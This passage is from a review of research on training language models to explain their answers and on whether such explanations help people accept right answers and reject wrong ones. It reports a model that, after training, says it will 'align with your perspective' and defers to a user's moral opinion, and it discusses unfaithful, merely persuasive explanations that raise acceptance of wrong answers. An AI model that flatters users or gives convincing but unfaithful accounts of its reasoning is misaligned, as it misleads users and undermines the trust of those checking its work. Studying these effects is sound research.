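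All of this training depends on changes that a person or an AI investigator thought to test. It also requires behaviour that varies. Guo and colleagues note that if a model refuses every harmful request whoever the user is, the correct explanation is always "would not change", and the model can learn to write that without examining anything. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) tries to widen the range of behaviour by giving many copies of a model different habits, such as answering maths questions correctly only when given a password, and training a single add-on to make each copy describe its own habit. The researchers then tested the add-on with copies not used in training, but they knew those copies' habits too.

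### What human-written explanations can still add

A truthful explanation may reveal a bad reason. In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut that their husband was saving, and says they think the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion but justified answering "no" by calling the act minor. After training, it argued that the act was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered "no". The new explanation is better evidence of how the model decides, but the model is as deferential as before.

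The reward is not meant to fix this, because it does not distinguish good reasons from bad ones. Hase and Potts warn that it can even increase the influence of cues if training gives too much weight to the cases where a chain of thought helps the simulator. In most of those cases a cue changed the answer, so the training encourages the model both to follow the cue and to say so. People still have to decide that a user's opinion is a poor reason for a moral judgement, and human-written explanations are one way to express such standards.

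Human explanations also provide ideas and vocabulary that behavioural labels lack. In the racing dog example, a behavioural label might record that removing "yard" would change the answer, but not that people don't usually have race tracks in their yards. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) builds its training explanations by putting the words that influence the model's predictions into fixed templates. These explanations are readable, much like highlights, but give little indication of why the words matter.

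The two kinds of training conflict if researchers apply both to the same sentence. When a hint has changed the model's answer to "Venus", the human-written target explanation is that Mercury has the smallest orbit, while the behavioural target is that the hint mattered. A model can't fully learn both as its reason for the answer, and users most need the truth in cases like this.

Researchers could avoid the conflict by using human explanations only where they fit the model. The sentence about race tracks implies that if the premise said the dog's owner had a race track in the yard, the answer should no longer be "contradiction". Researchers could make that change and keep the human sentence as a training target only if the model's answer changed as predicted. This would preserve the person's wording and knowledge while testing the explanation against the model's behaviour. It would be slower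 than removing a hint, because someone would have to derive a fair test from each sentence.

Another option is to train a model's decisions on human reasons and its reports on labels of its behaviour. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that the reports could stay accurate as the behaviour changes. They trained a model to explain its answers to ordinary questions while teaching it, without explanations, how to answer a set of nonsense questions. It then explained its behaviour on the nonsense questions correctly 90.5% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues found that a penalty for changes in behaviour kept a model's ordinary responses almost the same during explanation training, so developers could add this training last. However, the penalty didn't improve the model's predictions about itself. Li and colleagues instead suggest training a model's behaviour to match explanations that give good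 reasons, even if those explanations don't yet describe what the model does.

None of these experiments tested such a combination with human-written explanations. Researchers who try it will need to measure plausibility and faithfulness separately. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that people generally rated explanations from methods designed to improve faithfulness as less redundant and more helpful. But the thesis also concludes that plausibility and faithfulness need not improve together.

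## Do human-like explanations lead people to trust the right answers?

Explanations can make people feel more trust in a model, accept more of its answers, or get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and people accept 60 of each without explanations and 75 of each with them. The explanations make people trust the model more, but people still judge only half of its answers correctly, because they accept 15 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones. The explanations would have helped if people had accepted 75 of the right answers and only 45 of the wrong ones.

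To test whether trust is warranted, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues suggest making the model better or worse and measuring how much people's trust changes. They add that trust means little unless people depend on the model and have something to lose. An e-SNLI pair is so short that people can easily find the answer themselves, and they lose nothing if the model is wrong, so asking whether they trust a model on this task reveals little about trust.

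However, accepting a wrong answer isn't always a mistake. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes two identical hypothetical loan applications for which an AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, but nobody could have known from the applications which advice to reject. If an AI is almost always right and a person is right 60% of the time, the person should rely on the AI, even though its advice will occasionally be wrong. A fair test therefore measures whether people do better overall across many answers.

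### More acceptance, right or wrong

Many early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would raise their accuracy. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people got 51% right alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone got 87% right.

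Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. It was right 84% of the time when classifying beer and book reviews as positive or negative, and 65% of the time on questions from a law school admission test. Of the 1,626 crowd workers recruited, those who had help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words chosen by LIME or one of the researchers. For the law school questions, a researcher wrote the explanations by shortening those in a test preparation book and adding similar arguments for the options that the book didn't defend.

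On beer reviews, people got 82% right alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when highlights also explained the answer. Adding explanations to the answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and law school questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, accuracy was 5% higher with explanations when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on that task, so they may have learned to ignore the AI.

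Bansal and colleagues also compared LIME's highlights with the researcher's, in a design that showed evidence for both labels whenever the AI was unsure. On beer reviews, 53% of people found the researcher's highlights useful and 38% found LIME's useful, but people's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. This suggests that training only for plausibility may not improve people's accuracy, because a model that learned to highlight exactly as a person does would produce highlights like the researcher's. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations should be "informative, instead of just convincing".

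### Answers that people cannot check

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. They gave 125 secondary-school graduates maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and earned 25 cents for each one they correctly identified as right or wrong. Four of the eight were wrong.

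Participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only DeepSeek-R1's answers. The others also saw its full chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments on both sides. Other models wrote the summaries and arguments afterwards, so the arguments could not be a direct report of how DeepSeek-R1 had reached its answer.

Palod and colleagues report how many right answers people accepted (recall) and how many of all their judgements were correct (accuracy). Because half of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted follows from these two figures:

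$$\text{wrong answers accepted} = 1 + \text{recall} - 2 \times \text{accuracy}$$

When people see no explanation, this is 1 + 0.609 − 2 × 0.538 = 0.533. The shares that Palod and colleagues state directly differ slightly. The gap in the table is the difference between the first two columns, and would be zero if people accepted right and wrong answers equally often. The gap is in percentage points, and the other figures in the table are in per cent.

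| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Correct judgements | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9 | 53.3 | 7.6 | 53.8 | 47.3 |
| Chain of thought | 76.0 | 55.2 | 20.8 | 60.4 | 41.9 |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 64.6 | 52.2 | 12.4 | 56.2 | 43.6 |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0 | 58.4 | 16.6 | 58.3 | 43.9 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 | 60.4 | 40.9 |

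In Palod and colleagues' study, chains of thought and one-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 14 or 15 points. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by 2 points with a chain of thought and 5 with a one-sided argument. The paper concludes that both kinds of explanation are "persuasive but not informative", but these results don't support "not informative". An explanation that only persuaded people would raise acceptance of right and wrong answers about equally.

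Palod and colleagues also state that these explanations increased false trust, which they define as the share of *accepted* answers that were wrong. By this definition, false trust was highest when people saw no explanation. They attribute this to the users' limited knowledge, but people in the other four conditions came from the same population.

Of the explanations, only arguments on both sides clearly lowered the estimated share of wrong answers people accepted, from 53% to 47%. But people who saw a chain of thought made just as many correct judgements. Out of 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, they accepted about eight more of each than people who saw both sides. Which explanation is better therefore depends on whether accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. A hospital might prefer arguments on both sides because acting on a wrong answer could harm a patient.

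All of these comparisons are uncertain, because each condition produced only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. The margin of error for the difference between two conditions is therefore about 14 points, and probably more, since each person made several of the judgements. The changes in acceptance of wrong answers are well within that margin. Only the larger increases for right answers can be distinguished from chance, and only barely. Bansal and colleagues had also tried showing evidence for both sides, with about 100 people per condition, but this did not significantly improve final accuracy.

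People's ratings of helpfulness show that they are poor judges of whether an explanation is faithful. Palod and colleagues asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, even though a different model had written these afterwards, and for only 56.5% of the chains of thought. When people found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted the answer more often than when they found it unhelpful (87% against 36%), but they judged fewer answers correctly (56% against 67%). A confusing chain of thought may have been a useful warning, which could be lost if training made it read more smoothly.

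### Models trained on human explanations

These experiments used human-like explanations, but the models had not been specially trained on explanations that people wrote for the task. Few researchers have tested how users respond to models that were. After Strout and colleagues trained a network on highlights, crowd workers preferred the sentences it picked, but they were judging which evidence was more convincing, not whether to believe the network. The most relevant user studies involve images.

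In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022) tested two kinds of model that distinguish photographs of real faces from computer-generated ones. One kind learned only from labels, while the other also learned to focus on regions that people had marked. More than 1,200 people first judged 18 faces without help, then 18 more with a model's answer, a heat map of the regions it used, or both.

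Training on marked regions brought the models' heat maps closer to the regions that users themselves marked, with an average error of about 0.13 instead of 0.24, though a second measure of similarity barely changed. But people got about 56% right with either kind of heat map, the same as without any help. Seeing only the model's answer raised this to 59%, or 61% if the model had trained on marked regions. That model was more accurate, at about 60% compared with 50%. Training on human explanations therefore helped users by improving the model's answers, and showing users the model's own explanations added nothing. People who saw both the answer and the heat map agreed with the model more often than people who saw only the answer, but they were less accurate.

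Boyd and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the test of warranted trust. They told people that labels came from an AI but secretly set the labels to be right either 90% or 10% of the time. People agreed with the good labels 63% of the time and the bad ones 48% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign that people noticed the difference. Most of this gap would have appeared even if people had ignored the labels. Someone who gets 56% of faces right alone will agree by chance with about 55% of the good labels and 45% of the bad ones, so only about five of the 15 percentage points can reflect people's trust.

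The closest study to this question is *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, by Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024). Fourteen dermatologists explained the diagnoses of 3,611 images of melanomas and harmless moles by choosing features from a list and marking where they appeared. A model trained on these explanations detects the features and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two that indicate melanoma. Because the features it names determine its diagnosis, its explanations are more faithful than ones written after a diagnosis, but they don't show how it detects each feature.

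The researchers then had 116 clinicians diagnose images with the model's diagnoses alone and later with its explanations too. Most had also diagnosed images without any help.

| Measure | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% | No |
| Agreement with the model | 77.1% | 79.5% | Yes |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% | No |

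Explanations significantly raised the clinicians' trust in the model, by 17.5%, and their confidence in their own diagnoses, by 12%. Their accuracy without help was 66.2%, and nearly all of the improvement on that came from seeing the model's diagnoses rather than its explanations. The clinicians also agreed more often with the model when it was wrong. This increase could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with an increase of up to 11 points.

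The extra trust also didn't closely follow the model's reliability. The explanations came with the model's confidence, but clinicians' trust score averaged 6.95 when it was confident and 6.96 when it was not. Their trust depended much more on whether the model agreed with them, averaging 7.55 when it did and 4.8 when it didn't. When the two agreed, clinicians trusted the model very slightly more if it named the same features they had chosen earlier (a correlation of 0.09).

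A follow-up had a better result. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with the model's diagnoses alone to 82.7% when they also saw its explanations, a significant gain. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. However, they all saw the images first without explanations and then again with them, so some of the gain may have come from a second look. To rule this out, some dermatologists would have to look at the images a second time without explanations.

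### Following a chain of thought

Chains of thought give people more to check than a few highlighted words do, and how easily people can check them seems to depend on the format. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's solutions to maths, logic and general knowledge problems in six formats. They kept only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats, then planted one error in some of the solutions. The table gives the share of people who liked each format best overall, the share of correct solutions in which people reported an error, the share of planted errors that people located, and how much people would rely on the reasoning.

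| Format | Liked best | False alarms | Errors located | Reliance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.32 |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.04 |
| Plain steps, chosen by majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.37 |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.88 |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.52 |
| A template from earlier problems | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.54 |

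Lim and colleagues stress that the formats people prefer are not the ones that help them most, but the evidence for this is thin because the plan beat plain steps by only two votes. Plain steps also received the highest ratings for reliance and ease of understanding, so people's opinions of that format matched its usefulness fairly well. Each person looked for errors in one problem, so there are at most 50 judgements per format, and the differences in false alarms come from only a few of them. The large differences in locating errors are more convincing. People found nearly all the errors in plain steps but only about half of those in plans and templates.

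People do much worse when they have to identify which steps influenced the model. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, took chains of thought that two reasoning models wrote for easy maths problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model continue from the shortened text to see whether a later sentence changed. Then they showed 80 people the later sentence and four earlier ones, exactly one of which had changed it when deleted. People picked the correct sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody got more than 48% right. On the 25 questions where at least half of the people agreed on an answer, the most popular choice was right in only 40% of cases.

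In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters," and most readers would probably choose the earlier sentence that repeats the distance. The right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began its next one with "So first, maybe I should find".

Levy and colleagues conclude that people misunderstand how these models use language, but the example also suggests a less dramatic explanation. Deleting the sentence about the distance may have changed nothing because the original problem also gives the distance, while deleting the remark about going step by step may only have changed what the model wrote next. The information in a step can matter to the solution even when deleting that step has no effect. The low scores do show that people can't tell from reading a chain of thought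 which sentences affected the text that followed. Because the models solved every problem correctly, the scores don't show whether people would accept wrong answers.

Finding a planted error is a different task, because anyone who knows arithmetic can check whether 3 × 60 is 180 without knowing anything about the model.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

A plausible explanation can be useful even if it doesn't report what caused the answer. Suppose a model names Mercury as the closest planet to the sun only because of a hint, but explains that Mercury has the smallest orbit. The explanation is unfaithful, yet a user can look up the orbits and confirm the answer. A faithful explanation would mention the hint, which would make the user more careful but wouldn't show whether the answer was right.

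Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation should above all let people verify the answer. They compare this with how people often find an answer quickly and justify it afterwards. The justification doesn't describe how they found the answer, but others can still check it.

Their main example is a maze. An AI predicts that there is a way through and draws the path. Following a path takes seconds, much less time than finding one, so users can accept the correct paths and solve the maze themselves when a path runs into a wall. This can make the person and the AI together more accurate than either alone, even if the AI is often wrong.

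Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judge that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of them, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing people the AI's answer and confidence without an explanation was enough to produce the benefit. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, which could have influenced their choices.

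Verification works only if checking is easier than solving the problem and the explanation contains enough to settle the question. A highlighted sentence that gives Einstein's birthplace settles where he was born, if the source is reliable. Highlighted praise in a film review doesn't settle whether the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Even in the maze, a bad path doesn't prove that there is no good one. Fok and Weld expect that users would need to see the shortest path to each of three exits to verify which is nearest. By the same logic, ECQA's explanations, which cover why each option is right or wrong, should be more useful than explanations that cover only one option.

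Users also need to know enough to check the explanations. In the first melanoma study, clinicians with more experience of examining skin under magnification gained slightly more from the explanations (a correlation of 0.2), presumably because they could better see whether a feature the model named was really there. Palod and colleagues used exam problems that were meant to be too hard for people to check, so their results can't show how much explanations help users who can check them.

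Free-text explanations have an advantage here because they can state a fact for the user to check. This helps only if the human-written training examples include such facts, which those in CoS-E seldom do. Users must also bother to check. In the comments Bansal and colleagues analysed, only about 5% of the people who had seen explanations said they used them to check the AI's reasoning.

Some answers can't be checked at the time of the decision, however good the explanation is. Nobody could have confirmed from a pneumonia patient's records that they would survive. Doctors could reject the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death because the model was readable and they could see it was actually using that rule. A plausible explanation that cited the patient's age and blood pressure instead would have hidden the problem.
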